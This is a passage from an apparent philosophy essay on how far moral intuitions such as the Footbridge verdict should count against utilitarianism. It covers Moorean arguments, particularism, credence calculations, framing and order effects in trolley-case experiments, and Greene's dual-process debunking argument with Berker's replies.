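Utilitarians can complain that this doesn't identify any mistake in their reasoning. In *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?* (2014), McPherson explains why it may not need to. Four friends separately work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. Three get $18.62 and the fourth gets $16.27. Even if nobody has found the fourth friend's error, it is sensible to trust the three, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

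Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, argues that some moral claims are as secure as Moore's belief that he had hands. His main example is that it is wrong to commit genocide for recreation. That claim seems at least as plausible as any premise a sceptic could use against it, people don't need special expertise to see that it is true, and they don't usually infer it from anything else. Renford Bambrough had earlier used the example that a child about to have painful surgery should obviously get an anaesthetic.

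These examples work best against people who deny that there is any moral knowledge. They don't help much against utilitarians, who also condemn recreational genocide and would give the child an anaesthetic. Almost every serious moral theory agrees with the verdicts that nobody doubts. The verdicts that separate the theories, such as the one on Footbridge, are more controversial, so they give the Moorean a weaker argument against any particular theory.

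McPherson doubts that Moore's reply works well in ethics, even against sceptics. He treats confidence as only one sign that a belief has good evidence behind it. He also asks whether people without philosophical training share the belief, how many other beliefs they would have to change to give it up, and how well it fits with trusted methods such as those of science. Finally, he asks whether the belief has a credible explanation that would discredit it. In one of his examples, someone hears that a brick is mostly empty space, raps it with his knuckles and declares that physics must be wrong. He is very confident, but he has confused being solid with having no visible holes.

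The Footbridge verdict does moderately well on these tests. Most people are confident of it, but they could give it up without changing many other beliefs, whereas someone who stopped believing in the external world would have to give up nearly everything. Psychologists have also proposed several explanations of moral reactions that might discredit them. (Accepting utilitarianism as a whole would be a much bigger change, since it would affect what people think about promises, family and charity.)

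Common sense has also been badly wrong in ethics. McPherson imagines someone explaining the best arguments for racial and sexual equality to people who had always found inequality obviously acceptable. He strongly suspects that they couldn't reasonably have kept their old views once they understood the arguments. A Moorean might answer that physicists overturned common sense about bricks by making predictions that came true, which no moral theory has done. Fuqua credits Thomas Kelly with this explanation of why science can overrule common sense but philosophy can't. But the arguments for equality didn't rest on successful predictions either, and it would be odd to conclude that people were entitled to ignore them.

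### Verdicts without principles

Jonathan Dancy offers a different reason to side with verdicts: there may be no true general theory for them to conflict with. According to his view, particularism, there are few or no true moral principles, and people can judge well without any. He argues that a fact can count in favour of an act in one situation and not in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it stops being one if the borrower discovers that he stole the book from a library.

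Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that this doesn't rule out principles, because a principle can include the exception, such as "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it". Dancy would expect further exceptions, and there is no obvious way to prove that the list ends. Utilitarians can also accept the example of the book. They think returning it is right when this does the most good and wrong when it doesn't, so they agree that the moral importance of having borrowed it depends on the circumstances. On their theory, only well-being always counts in the same direction. To refute them, Dancy needs to show that even well-being sometimes fails to count in an act's favour. A sadist's pleasure in his victim's pain might be an example, but utilitarians would dispute it.

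Someone who takes particularism seriously should list it separately from the catch-all, because particularists deny that there is a complete theory to find. If she gives it 20%, all the general theories together can have at most 80%. Particularism implies no verdict on Footbridge, so she will have to judge each case separately on the assumption that particularism is true. She should also be wary of drawing lessons from Footbridge for real decisions. For Dancy, an imaginary case can remind people that a feature may matter, but it can't prove that the feature matters in the same way elsewhere.

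Shelly Kagan denies that cases and principles contrast so sharply. *Motivating the Problem* (2007), a course handout, reports his view that a verdict on a "particular" case is really about a type of case. Someone who judges that pushing the man is wrong doesn't know his name or what he had for breakfast, so she has in effect judged that it is wrong to push anyone in that situation, which is already a narrow principle.

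### Trusting the theory

Kagan describes in *Thinking about Cases* (2001) how philosophers test a moral theory by checking what it implies about cases, treating their own verdicts much as scientists treat observations. According to the handout, Kagan thinks we trust our eyes partly because our best theory of the physical world confirms most of what we see. Moral verdicts would deserve similar trust if a good theory both matched most of them and explained why morality had the features they suggest. He has argued that no plausible theory does this.

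People also disagree about cases, and Kagan doesn't think we can treat one side as morally colour-blind. In Footbridge, someone who would push the man may miss the moral importance of using him as a means, while someone who refuses may miss the importance of the four extra lives. Kagan concludes that many of our verdicts must be mistaken, but he is sceptical of attempts to dismiss them all.

Peter Singer went further in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974). He suggested that everyday verdicts might be left over from abandoned religions and from customs that had once helped groups survive. He thought that, if so, it would be best to forget them and start again from "as near as we can get to self-evident moral axioms". Lerner and Leslie (2013), who quote this passage, contrast his approach with the milder strategy of keeping the verdicts while finding some special reason to trust general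 principles more.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian whom Singer was defending, thought some principles were evident to anyone who reflected on them carefully. One was that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. Schmidt explains in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge* that, on Singer's reading, everyday verdicts don't justify such principles. If the verdicts agree with utilitarianism, that only helps to persuade people who trust the verdicts.

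Sidgwick accepted a principle that felt obvious only if it passed four tests, which Hurka (2014) lists in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*. The principle must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, it must be consistent with other self-evident principles, and people must generally agree on it. Sidgwick thought the rules of common-sense morality failed these tests. For example, almost everyone accepts that people should keep their promises, but this rule is vague. It doesn't settle whether someone must keep a promise if circumstances have changed completely and the person she made it to has died and can't release her. Once philosophers add enough exceptions to settle such questions, the rule no longer seems obvious and people stop agreeing on it.

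Hurka argues that Sidgwick's own principles have the same fault. Most people agree that, other things being equal, they should promote everyone's good equally. But W. D. Ross could accept this and still refuse to break a promise for a slightly better outcome. To derive utilitarianism, Sidgwick needs the principle to outweigh every other consideration, and in that form it is neither obvious nor widely accepted. The student could be 95% sure that a stranger's well-being matters as much as her own and still give U a credence of only 5%.

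Anyone who wants to overrule the Footbridge verdict with a self-evident principle faces a serious problem. The principle that seems self-evident is compatible with refusing to push, so they would need the one that requires pushing, which doesn't seem self-evident.

### Ways out of the conflict

The student could lower both credences in proportion until they add up to 1, which would leave her about 70% sure that pushing is wrong and about 30% sure of U. But this treats the two original figures as equally well founded, and they may not be. If she gave U 40% mainly because it was simple, before considering what it implied about cases, she should cut that figure. If her 95% only measured how strongly she recoiled, and she would expect to recoil just as strongly if U were true, she should cut the 95% instead.

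When the evidence for two conflicting claims is nearly equal, McPherson recommends believing neither. He imagines two friends, one of whom remembers a kitchen as beige and the other as yellow. If the second friend is slightly more observant, it makes sense to bet on yellow but not to believe it. The student could likewise lean towards the Footbridge verdict without accepting it.

She could also restate the theory. Brad Hooker defends a form of rule consequentialism on which an act is wrong when it breaks the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. In a utilitarian version, only well-being would count in judging those results, and the rules would probably forbid killing one innocent person to save five. If the student assigns 35% credence to this version and 5% to U, she can have 40% credence in utilitarianism broadly understood and still be 95% sure that pushing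 is wrong.

But she needs a reason to move the credence from U to the new version, besides wanting to avoid the conflict. If Bentham persuaded her because he cared only about pleasure and pain, it is hard to see why she should follow a rule when breaking it would cause less pain. Sidgwick warned that a principle might stop being self-evident when philosophers qualified it to avoid a conflict. He was thinking of rules such as promise-keeping, but the warning applies to utilitarians too.

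Finally, the student could deny that U permits the push. Suppose she gives U 40%, and let *e* be the probability that U permits the push if U is true. The limit then becomes:

P(pushing is wrong) ≤ 1 − 0.4*e*

If *e* is 0.5, she can be up to 80% sure that pushing is wrong. To be 95% sure, she needs *e* to be no more than 0.125. A value that low might be reasonable for a real bridge, but in Footbridge as stipulated *e* is close to 1. If she was picturing a more realistic case, her 95% applies to that case and not to Footbridge, so it doesn't conflict with U.

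She might also be sure of something weaker than the verdict. In Ross's example, someone who has promised to meet a friend comes across the injured victims of an accident. He should stop to help, although he still has a duty to keep the promise and may owe his friend something for breaking it. Hurka points out that these duties don't contradict each other, because each holds only if other things are equal. Similarly, the student may be 95% sure that there is a very strong reason not to push the man but only 60% sure that it outweighs the reason to save five lives. A utilitarian can agree that the man's death is a strong reason against pushing.

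### Why full theories seldom deserve high credence

Moore's "let alone all four" also applies to moral theories, which combine many claims. Utilitarianism combines at least five:

1. Whether an act is right depends only on how good the outcomes are.
2. Only well-being makes outcomes good.
3. Everyone's well-being counts equally.
4. The total matters, rather than the average or how evenly people share it.
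5. Only the act with the best outcome is right.

The probability of all five is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of each later claim given the ones before it. Suppose the woman is 50% sure of the first claim and 80% sure of each later one, given those before it. (These figures are invented.) Her credence in utilitarianism should then be

0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.20

She finds every claim at least as likely as not, and four of them quite likely, but she should still be 80% sure that the whole theory is false. This calculation doesn't assume that the claims are independent. If accepting the first claim made her 95% sure of each of the others, her credence in utilitarianism would be about 41%. It could never exceed 50%, because she is only 50% sure of the first claim.

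This doesn't make deontology more likely, because a complete deontological theory is also a conjunction of many claims. Its supporters must say which acts it forbids, what counts as using someone as a means, whether the ban still applies when enough lives are at stake, and what people should do when every option breaks a rule. If the woman gives 50% to the claim that rightness depends on more than outcomes, and 80% to each of four further claims in turn, this theory also gets about 20%. The odds between the two theories are still 1 : 1, and the remaining 60% or so goes to other versions of each family and to other theories.

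A critic should compare utilitarianism with an equally detailed deontology, or compare consequentialism with the general claim that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. That claim describes a whole family of theories, so comparing it with all five of utilitarianism's claims can unfairly make utilitarianism look worse than its rivals.

The woman can reasonably be surer of a verdict than of any theory that explains it, because many theories can support the same verdict. This doesn't favour the verdict that pushing is wrong over its opposite, because many theories could also support pushing. With 20% credence in each of the two detailed theories, she must have at least 20% credence that pushing is wrong, since deontology entails it, and at most 80%, since utilitarianism rules it out. Her exact credence within that range depends on what the other theories imply.

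McPherson's main example is someone who sees nothing wrong with drinking a glass of milk. Tom Regan argues that animals have rights because they are subjects of experience, and that it is wrong to consume products made by violating those rights. James Rachels argues, without relying on rights, that farming causes great suffering without a good enough reason, and that it is wrong to buy and consume what it produces. Because each argument needs several controversial premises, a milk drinker could give each complete set of premises only a 30% chance of being true. But if either set is true, drinking the milk is wrong. The probability that at least one set is true is at least 30%, and it is 60% if the two sets can't both be true. She can therefore be at most 70% sure that drinking milk is permissible, and perhaps only 40%.

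## Correcting for framing and order effects

A verdict can depend on the wording of a case as well as on what happens in it. In Switch, a case similar to Footbridge, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) reports that people were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. Under both wordings, participants knew that five people would live and one would die.

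Psychologists call this a framing effect, and they call it an order effect when a verdict depends on which other cases a person has just considered. Both matter to the woman in the two-theory example because she has been treating her recoil from the push as evidence that pushing is wrong. If slightly different words would have removed the recoil, it is weaker evidence than she thought.

If someone would call an act wrong under one wording and permissible under another, one of her answers must be false, because the moral facts are the same in both versions. We can know this without knowing which answer is false. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to thinking it wrong when the case is read out in a Scottish accent. The choice between "save" and "kill" seems just as irrelevant.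 Framing effects are therefore a rare kind of evidence about the reliability of moral judgments that doesn't depend on a moral theory, though it does assume that the two versions are morally equivalent, which people sometimes dispute.

### How far verdicts move

In the best-known framing experiment, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", only 22% chose it.

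Most framing effects are smaller. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants to compare people's judgments when the same outcomes were described as gains or as losses. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations. Journals probably publish large effects more readily than small ones, and an unusual number of the results lay just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adjusting for missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.22. If people are about evenly split on a question, an effect of 0.50 means that rewording it changes the share giving a particular answer by roughly 20 percentage points, compared with about 9 for an effect of 0.22.

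Order effects are less consistent. Petrinovich and O'Neill found that order affected answers when a series contained only one kind of dilemma, but made no major difference in two series with other dilemmas. Answers to Footbridge seem fairly stable. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues that Demaree-Cotton cites, 94% of participants found it acceptable to turn the trolley in Switch if they saw that case first, and 78% did if they saw Footbridge first. The share who found it acceptable to push in Footbridge was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

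### Philosophers and the order of cases

Many philosophers have replied that trained people are less easily swayed by framing and order. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, call this the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by giving professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of cases in different orders. One pair compared killing someone as a means of saving five people with killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Across all groups, 70% rated the two acts equally good or bad when they saw the killing as a means first, but only 54% did when they saw it second. The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

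The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Of those who saw the side-effect cases first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the other cases first.

In a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one version of the other case, someone pushes a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar, and in another, someone pulls a lever that drops a person in front of it.

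Switch had an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Push's average changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Of the people who saw Switch first, 24% rated the two cases the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. There was no sign that philosophers were less affected than the other academics.

They also looked for philosophers who might be immune to order effects. Among the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they'd had a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Of the professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figure rose only from 42% to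 52%. This difference between specialists and other philosophers may be due to chance, since there were only 99 specialists and many such comparisons.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but their order effects were no smaller.

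Wording influenced the philosophers just as much. In versions of the disease problem, 79% chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would die, and 32% did when they gave the number who would be saved. Some may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because the same words should then have had the same effect in the second problem people saw, and experts should have known the numbers were exact.

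### "You" and "Jim"

In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) varied who had to act in a well-known case by Bernard Williams. A traveller in a South American town finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to release the other nineteen if the traveller shoots one himself. Some participants read that the traveller was "you" and others that he was "Jim".

Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said that "you" had a moral obligation to shoot and 53% said that Jim did. Among 62 professional philosophers, the figures were 36% for "you" and 9% for Jim. The framing affected the two groups in opposite directions. The same happened with Switch. In an earlier study by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 65% of undergraduates thought that "you" could permissibly turn the trolley and 90% thought that "John" could. When Tobia and colleagues asked 49 philosophers, the figures were 89%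 for "you" and 64% for "John".

These samples are small, and the two versions may not be equivalent. Demaree-Cotton points out that a reader knows far more about her own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and might cope differently than he would with the memory of the shooting. Tobia and colleagues reply that a philosopher who relies on such differences has to show that they exist. Merely believing that her motives are better than Jim's isn't enough, because a false belief of that kind would be another reason to distrust her verdicts. This is a fair demand, but until someone meets it, the experiment is weaker evidence of error than an experiment that only rewords the outcomes.

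### From framing to unreliability

In 2008, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, later one of McDonald's co-authors, used such findings to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral intuitions are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in five steps:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions aren't justified without confirmation by inference.
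2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions aren't justified without confirmation by inference.

Demaree-Cotton replies that step 2 ignores how large the effects are. A thermometer that is occasionally a degree out can still be a good thermometer. She uses the difference between two groups to estimate how likely it is that someone would have given a different verdict if only the frame had changed.

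One of Demaree-Cotton's examples, from an experiment by Haidt and Baron, concerns a man who lies about a defect to sell his car. Some participants first read that the buyer was a stranger and later that she was a friend, and others read the versions in the opposite order. The share who thought it worse to cheat the friend was 88% in the first group and 66% in the second. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22% of such verdicts depended on the order. Across 30 effects of this kind, an average of about 20% of verdicts would have changed. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error was too high for a belief to be justified, and 20% is well below that.

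McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton left out many published studies and that a difference between groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their minds. The second point is right. Suppose 60% of the people who read one wording call an act permissible, and 40% of those who read another wording do. The difference is 20 points, but everyone's answer would depend on the wording if 60% of people would call the act permissible only under the first wording and the other 40% only under the second. The difference therefore gives only the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the wording. The contrast between philosophers and undergraduates in the Jim experiment suggests that such opposite reactions occur.

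The choice of studies matters too. Demaree-Cotton excluded the disease problem because participants say which programme they favour, not which is morally right. McDonald and colleagues included it, and it makes up nearly half of their results, but their uncorrected average still corresponds to a difference of roughly 20 points, about the same as hers. They conclude that moral judgments are less reliable than she suggests, but their case depends less on the size of the difference than on how they interpret it and how serious moral mistakes can be.

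Demaree-Cotton sometimes calls verdicts that stay the same "reliable", which is too generous. The 80% figure measures stability, and even a perfectly stable verdict can be false. For example, someone brought up to think that slaves deserve their position could give that answer whatever the wording or order.

Someone assigning credences can give less weight to a less stable verdict, so she doesn't have to decide whether 80% is good enough to call the verdict justified.

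### When a change of mind is reasonable

An order effect may be a sign that someone has learned something. Suppose one person judges Switch first and thinks it fine to turn the trolley. Another judges Footbridge first, notices how much it matters to him that one man would die for the sake of five, and then judges Switch more harshly. They disagree about Switch, but the second person had more to base his judgment on.

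Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, call this an updating effect. They distinguish it from a genuine ordering effect, in which people who have considered all the same cases still disagree because they considered them in different orders. They regard only genuine ordering effects as suspicious in themselves. They also point out that order influences perception, memory and responses to testimony, so rejecting every judgment that is sensitive to order would mean rejecting most of what people believe.

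Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated each trolley case before seeing the next, so some of the shifts could be updating effects. This explains newcomers' shifts better than those of ethicists, who have usually known both cases for years. The question about double effect came after all the cases, so a difference in answers between orders is a genuine ordering effect. Among philosophers, the share endorsing the doctrine differed by 16 points between orders in 2012, but in 2015 it was 59% in one order and 62% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for order effects in philosophers is therefore weakest for genuine ordering effects, which would be the hardest to excuse.

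Bayes's theorem gives a way to tell the two kinds apart. If the woman considers Footbridge and then Switch, she multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio for each case, and the second ratio must allow for her reaction to the first case. She should end with the same odds if she considers the cases in the opposite order. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, calls this requirement order independence and notes that research on how people revise beliefs over time has largely focused on it. The woman can allow for updating by going back to Footbridge after considering the other cases and replacing her first reaction with her later one.

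### Discounting a verdict

The remaining instability calls for a correction. Suppose the woman's response to Footbridge reflects the case with probability *q*, and is otherwise a coin toss, decided by whichever wording or order she happened to meet. Before allowing for this, she thought her recoil had a probability of 0.9 on deontology (D) and 0.6 on utilitarianism (U), a ratio of 1.5. The corrected probabilities are

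P(recoil | D) = 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)

P(recoil | U) = 0.6*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.8, these come to 0.82 and 0.58, and the ratio falls to about 1.41. If *q* is 0.5, they come to 0.70 and 0.55, and the ratio is about 1.27. Starting from even odds, her credence in D rises to 59% or 56% respectively, instead of 60%. These values of *q* are invented too, though 0.8 matches Demaree-Cotton's average. A value near 0.5 might be right if several frames could sway her. If three independent frames each had a 20% chance of deciding her answer, the probability that none of them did would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

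The correction is small because her recoil was already weak evidence. It is much larger for the deontologist who thought the recoil had a probability of 0.95 on D and 0.1 on U. When *q* is 0.8, his ratio falls from 9.5 to about 4.8, and his credence in D falls from 90% to 83%. When *q* is 0.5, his ratio falls to 2.4 and his credence to 71%.

There is also an upper limit. Even if someone would always recoil on D and never on U apart from the coin tosses, the ratio can't exceed

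(1 + *q*) / (1 − *q*)

which is 9 when *q* is 0.8 and 3 when it is 0.5. To become 95% sure of D from even odds, she needs a ratio of 19, which a single reaction can't supply unless *q* is at least 0.9. A feeling of near-certainty about one case therefore requires a reaction that almost never depends on the frame.

For Footbridge, a *q* above 0.9 may be reasonable if we consider only order effects, since the experiments found little or no change. It would be too high for Switch, and for the judgment that the two cases differ morally, which shifted by 21 points in the 2015 study. Judgments about which features of a case matter at all may be steadier than either. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing didn't affect them.

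The coin toss also assumes that she doesn't know which way the frame was influencing her. If she heard Footbridge in words that encourage people to call the push wrong, a 20% chance of following the wording raises the probability that she recoils to 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92 on D and 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68 on U, so the ratio is about 1.35. If the words encouraged her to approve and she recoiled anyway, the wording can't explain her reaction, and the ratio stays at 1.5. Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point about her percentages, but she uses the average because people outside a laboratory seldom know which frame is influencing them.

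The woman should check that her 0.9 and 0.6 don't already allow for framing. If she reached them by asking how often people recoil from the push in whatever version they come across, the numbers already include the effects of wording, and multiplying by *q* would count those effects twice.

### Averaging over versions

She can also try to remove the error by considering several versions of the case. Suppose one description encourages approval and another encourages disapproval, and she recoils from the push in both. Someone who just followed the wording would have given two different answers, so her ratio returns to 1.5. If her answers differ, then on this simple model they show only that she follows the wording, and she should stay at even odds.

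Averaging a person's answers to both versions works less well in practice because people remember their first answer and may try to be consistent with it. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problems, participants who had just seen the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. A group can avoid this problem by showing each member only one version, with half seeing each, and averaging their answers. But if one order helps people notice something important that they miss in the other, the average will be further from the truth than the answers from the better order alone.

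Averaging over wordings can't help if every version pushes in the same direction. Suppose all ten of her cases against utilitarianism describe the act as killing, and there is a 20% chance that she is the kind of person who recoils whenever she reads that word. If she isn't, her reactions are independent and have their original probabilities. The ratio for all ten is then

(0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.2) ≈ 2.3

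and her credence in D is about 70%. If each reaction had its own separate 20% chance of being a coin toss, the ratio would be about 32 and her credence 97%. Demaree-Cotton notes that existing experiments can't tell whether a fifth of people are always swayed or everyone is swayed a fifth of the time.

The 2015 study may contain a bias that averaging over orders would not remove. Across both orders, participants on average rated pushing the hiker worse (5.3) than dropping someone with a lever (4.5), although both acts use a person's death to save five. If physical contact makes an act seem worse without making it worse, the rating for the push is too high in both orders, and so is the average.

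## Correcting for the origins of intuitions

Pushing a man to his death seems worse than killing him just as surely by pulling a lever. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, traces this difference to evolution, following a suggestion by the psychologist Joshua Greene. For most of human history, people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and they evolved a quick emotional response to such violence. Killing someone by pulling a lever became possible too recently for a similar response to evolve. If this explains why the woman in the two-theory example recoils from the push, her recoil may have nothing to do with whether pushing is wrong.

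Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It is meant to show that a belief's origin gives no reason to think the belief true, which is different from showing that it is false. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. *Causal premise.* A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. *Epistemic premise.* That process doesn't track the truth.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

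Kahane's simplest example of a process that doesn't track the truth is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much. The causal premise, that a belief came from such a process, is hard to establish because every belief has causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity. The debunker has to show that nothing that tracks the truth also shaped the belief. Intuitions are easier to debunk than scientific theories because people usually have no further reasons for them.

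### Back to the prior

The woman had assigned a probability of 0.3 to the claim that her reaction depended on whether pushing is in fact wrong. If the debunking argument succeeds completely, that probability falls to 0. Her recoil is then equally probable on deontology (D) and utilitarianism (U), so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she goes from 60 : 40 back to 50 : 50. Derek Parfit made the same point without numbers in a passage that Kahane quotes. If evolution would have given us an attitude whether or not it was justified, our having it is no reason to think it justified.

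The argument only returns to U the ten points that D gained from her recoil. It provides no evidence that pushing is right. If she had given U 80% before thinking about Footbridge, the recoil would have lowered this to about 73%, and debunking the recoil would restore it to 80%.

The recovery can be large when the debunked evidence was the main evidence against a theory. Suppose someone else starts with 80% credence in U but thinks his recoil has a probability of 0.95 if D is true and 0.1 if U is true. The recoil lowers his credence in U to about 30%, and debunking it returns his credence to 80%.

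To bring the woman's credence in D down to 50%, the debunker has to rule out any chance that her recoil depends on the moral facts. Showing that evolution has made people recoil very readily isn't enough. Suppose she would be certain to recoil if her reaction didn't depend on the moral facts, but she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that it does. Her recoil then has a probability of 1 on D and 0.7 on U, which leaves her credence in D at about 59%.

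### Brain scans and reaction times

Greene and his colleagues tried to find out what produces such reactions. According to their dual-process theory, fast emotional processes drive typically deontological judgments, while slower and less emotional reasoning drives typically consequentialist ones, and the two compete. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that this reverses a familiar picture of deontologists as the ones who follow reason.

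In 2001, Greene's group published two experiments, each with nine people who answered questions inside a brain scanner. In the second, participants read 22 "personal" moral dilemmas, 19 "impersonal" ones and 20 non-moral ones, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester, and pressed a button to say whether an act was appropriate. A dilemma was personal if the act would seriously injure particular people and did more than redirect an existing threat. This definition made Footbridge personal and the trolley driver case impersonal. A study in 2004 added 32 people.

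Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with abstract reasoning. Greene also predicted that people who approved of a personal harm would answer slowly, because they had to overcome an emotional response. In 2001, "appropriate" answers to personal dilemmas took 6.8 seconds on average and "inappropriate" answers took 5.0. Singer inferred that the people who approved of the push had felt the same aversion as everyone else and had overcome it by reasoning.

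The reaction times turned out not to support this. Some of the personal dilemmas were easy. One asked whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him, and almost everyone quickly said no. Such cases can account for the whole difference in average time between "yes" and "no" answers. Suppose ten people say no to an easy case in 3 seconds, and ten people split evenly over a hard one, all taking 7 seconds. The average is 7 seconds for "yes" and about 4.3 for "no", even though both answers took equally long on the hard case. Other researchers reanalysed the 2001 data and found that it went against Greene's prediction. In his *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) accepts that the reaction times add no support, though he rejects Berker's charge that his statistical test was invalid.

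Later experiments gave the theory better support. In 2008, Greene's group had people judge difficult personal dilemmas while doing another demanding task. The task slowed their consequentialist answers but not their deontological ones, even after the researchers removed the cases that had distorted the earlier result. But it didn't make consequentialist answers less common, and Berker thinks the theory predicts that it should have. Greene denies that this counts against him. Other researchers found that patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion approved of more personal harms than other people did. In another experiment, people who had just watched a comedy clip were more likely to approve of the push than people who had watched a dull documentary, but the clips made no such difference in the trolley driver case.

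The division between emotional deontologists and reasoning consequentialists is less secure. Activity in one region associated with emotion predicted *consequentialist* answers to personal dilemmas. When Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify 41 of the dilemmas, a majority saw a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 15. Dale and Gawronski report in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected the dual-process theory on empirical grounds. The experiments make it likely that emotion contributes to people's aversion to the push, but they don't show that deontology as a whole is based on emotion.

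### From psychology to ethics

Berker accepts that something like the dual-process theory may be true, but he denies that it gives us a reason to trust consequentialist intuitions more than deontological ones. If critics object that deontological intuitions are emotional, they have to show that emotions mislead people about morality, and many philosophers think emotions help people to see moral truths. If they object that emotions are crude shortcuts, we would need to know the right answers in ethics to tell how often the shortcuts go wrong. And if they object that deontological intuitions evolved, the capacity to make consequentialist judgments presumably evolved too.

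Berker thinks Singer and Greene have a better argument than these:

1. The emotional reactions behind deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So these intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant and don't deserve our trust.

Singer defends the second step by asking why it should matter whether someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only recently. Berker's main objection is that Singer is relying on a moral intuition, and once we accept it, the argument doesn't need the neuroscience. It would be just as good if deontological intuitions came from the most unemotional part of the brain. A deontologist could also make the same kind of argument against consequentialist intuitions, by saying that they ignore something morally relevant, such as the fact that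 the man on the bridge gains nothing from the five lives his death saves.

Greene replies with an example. Research suggests that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. To conclude that some of those decisions are unfair, we also need the moral premise that race should make no difference, and no experiment can supply that. But we couldn't tell from the premise alone that juries were violating it. Greene concedes that brain scans aren't essential to his argument, because his theory is about psychology and other kinds of evidence could support it.

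This is a good reply, and most of the remaining disagreement is about the first step. Berker says that no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters whether someone kills with his bare hands or from a distance, and he doubts that deontologists' intuitions respond to anything so crude. Frances Kamm invented a case in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the turntable round, but the turntable will crush a bystander. This counts as a personal harm under Greene's definition, yet Kamm finds the push permissible.

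Greene has since given up that definition. In 2009, he and his colleagues proposed that people respond to intended harm involving "personal force", where the force on the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. They also checked whether participants had objected to the push in Footbridge because they doubted it would save the five. Such doubts explained only about 10% of the difference between Footbridge and Switch. Berker objects that they didn't test some obvious alternatives. For example, forcing the man off the bridge by threatening him with a knife involves no personal force, but it would be surprising if most people approved of it.

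Personal force could explain why Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated pushing someone worse than dropping them with a lever. But they also rated dropping someone worse than turning the trolley in Switch, so personal force probably explains only part of the aversion to pushing. The rest may be a response to using a person as a means, which D forbids.

### Debunking part of the evidence

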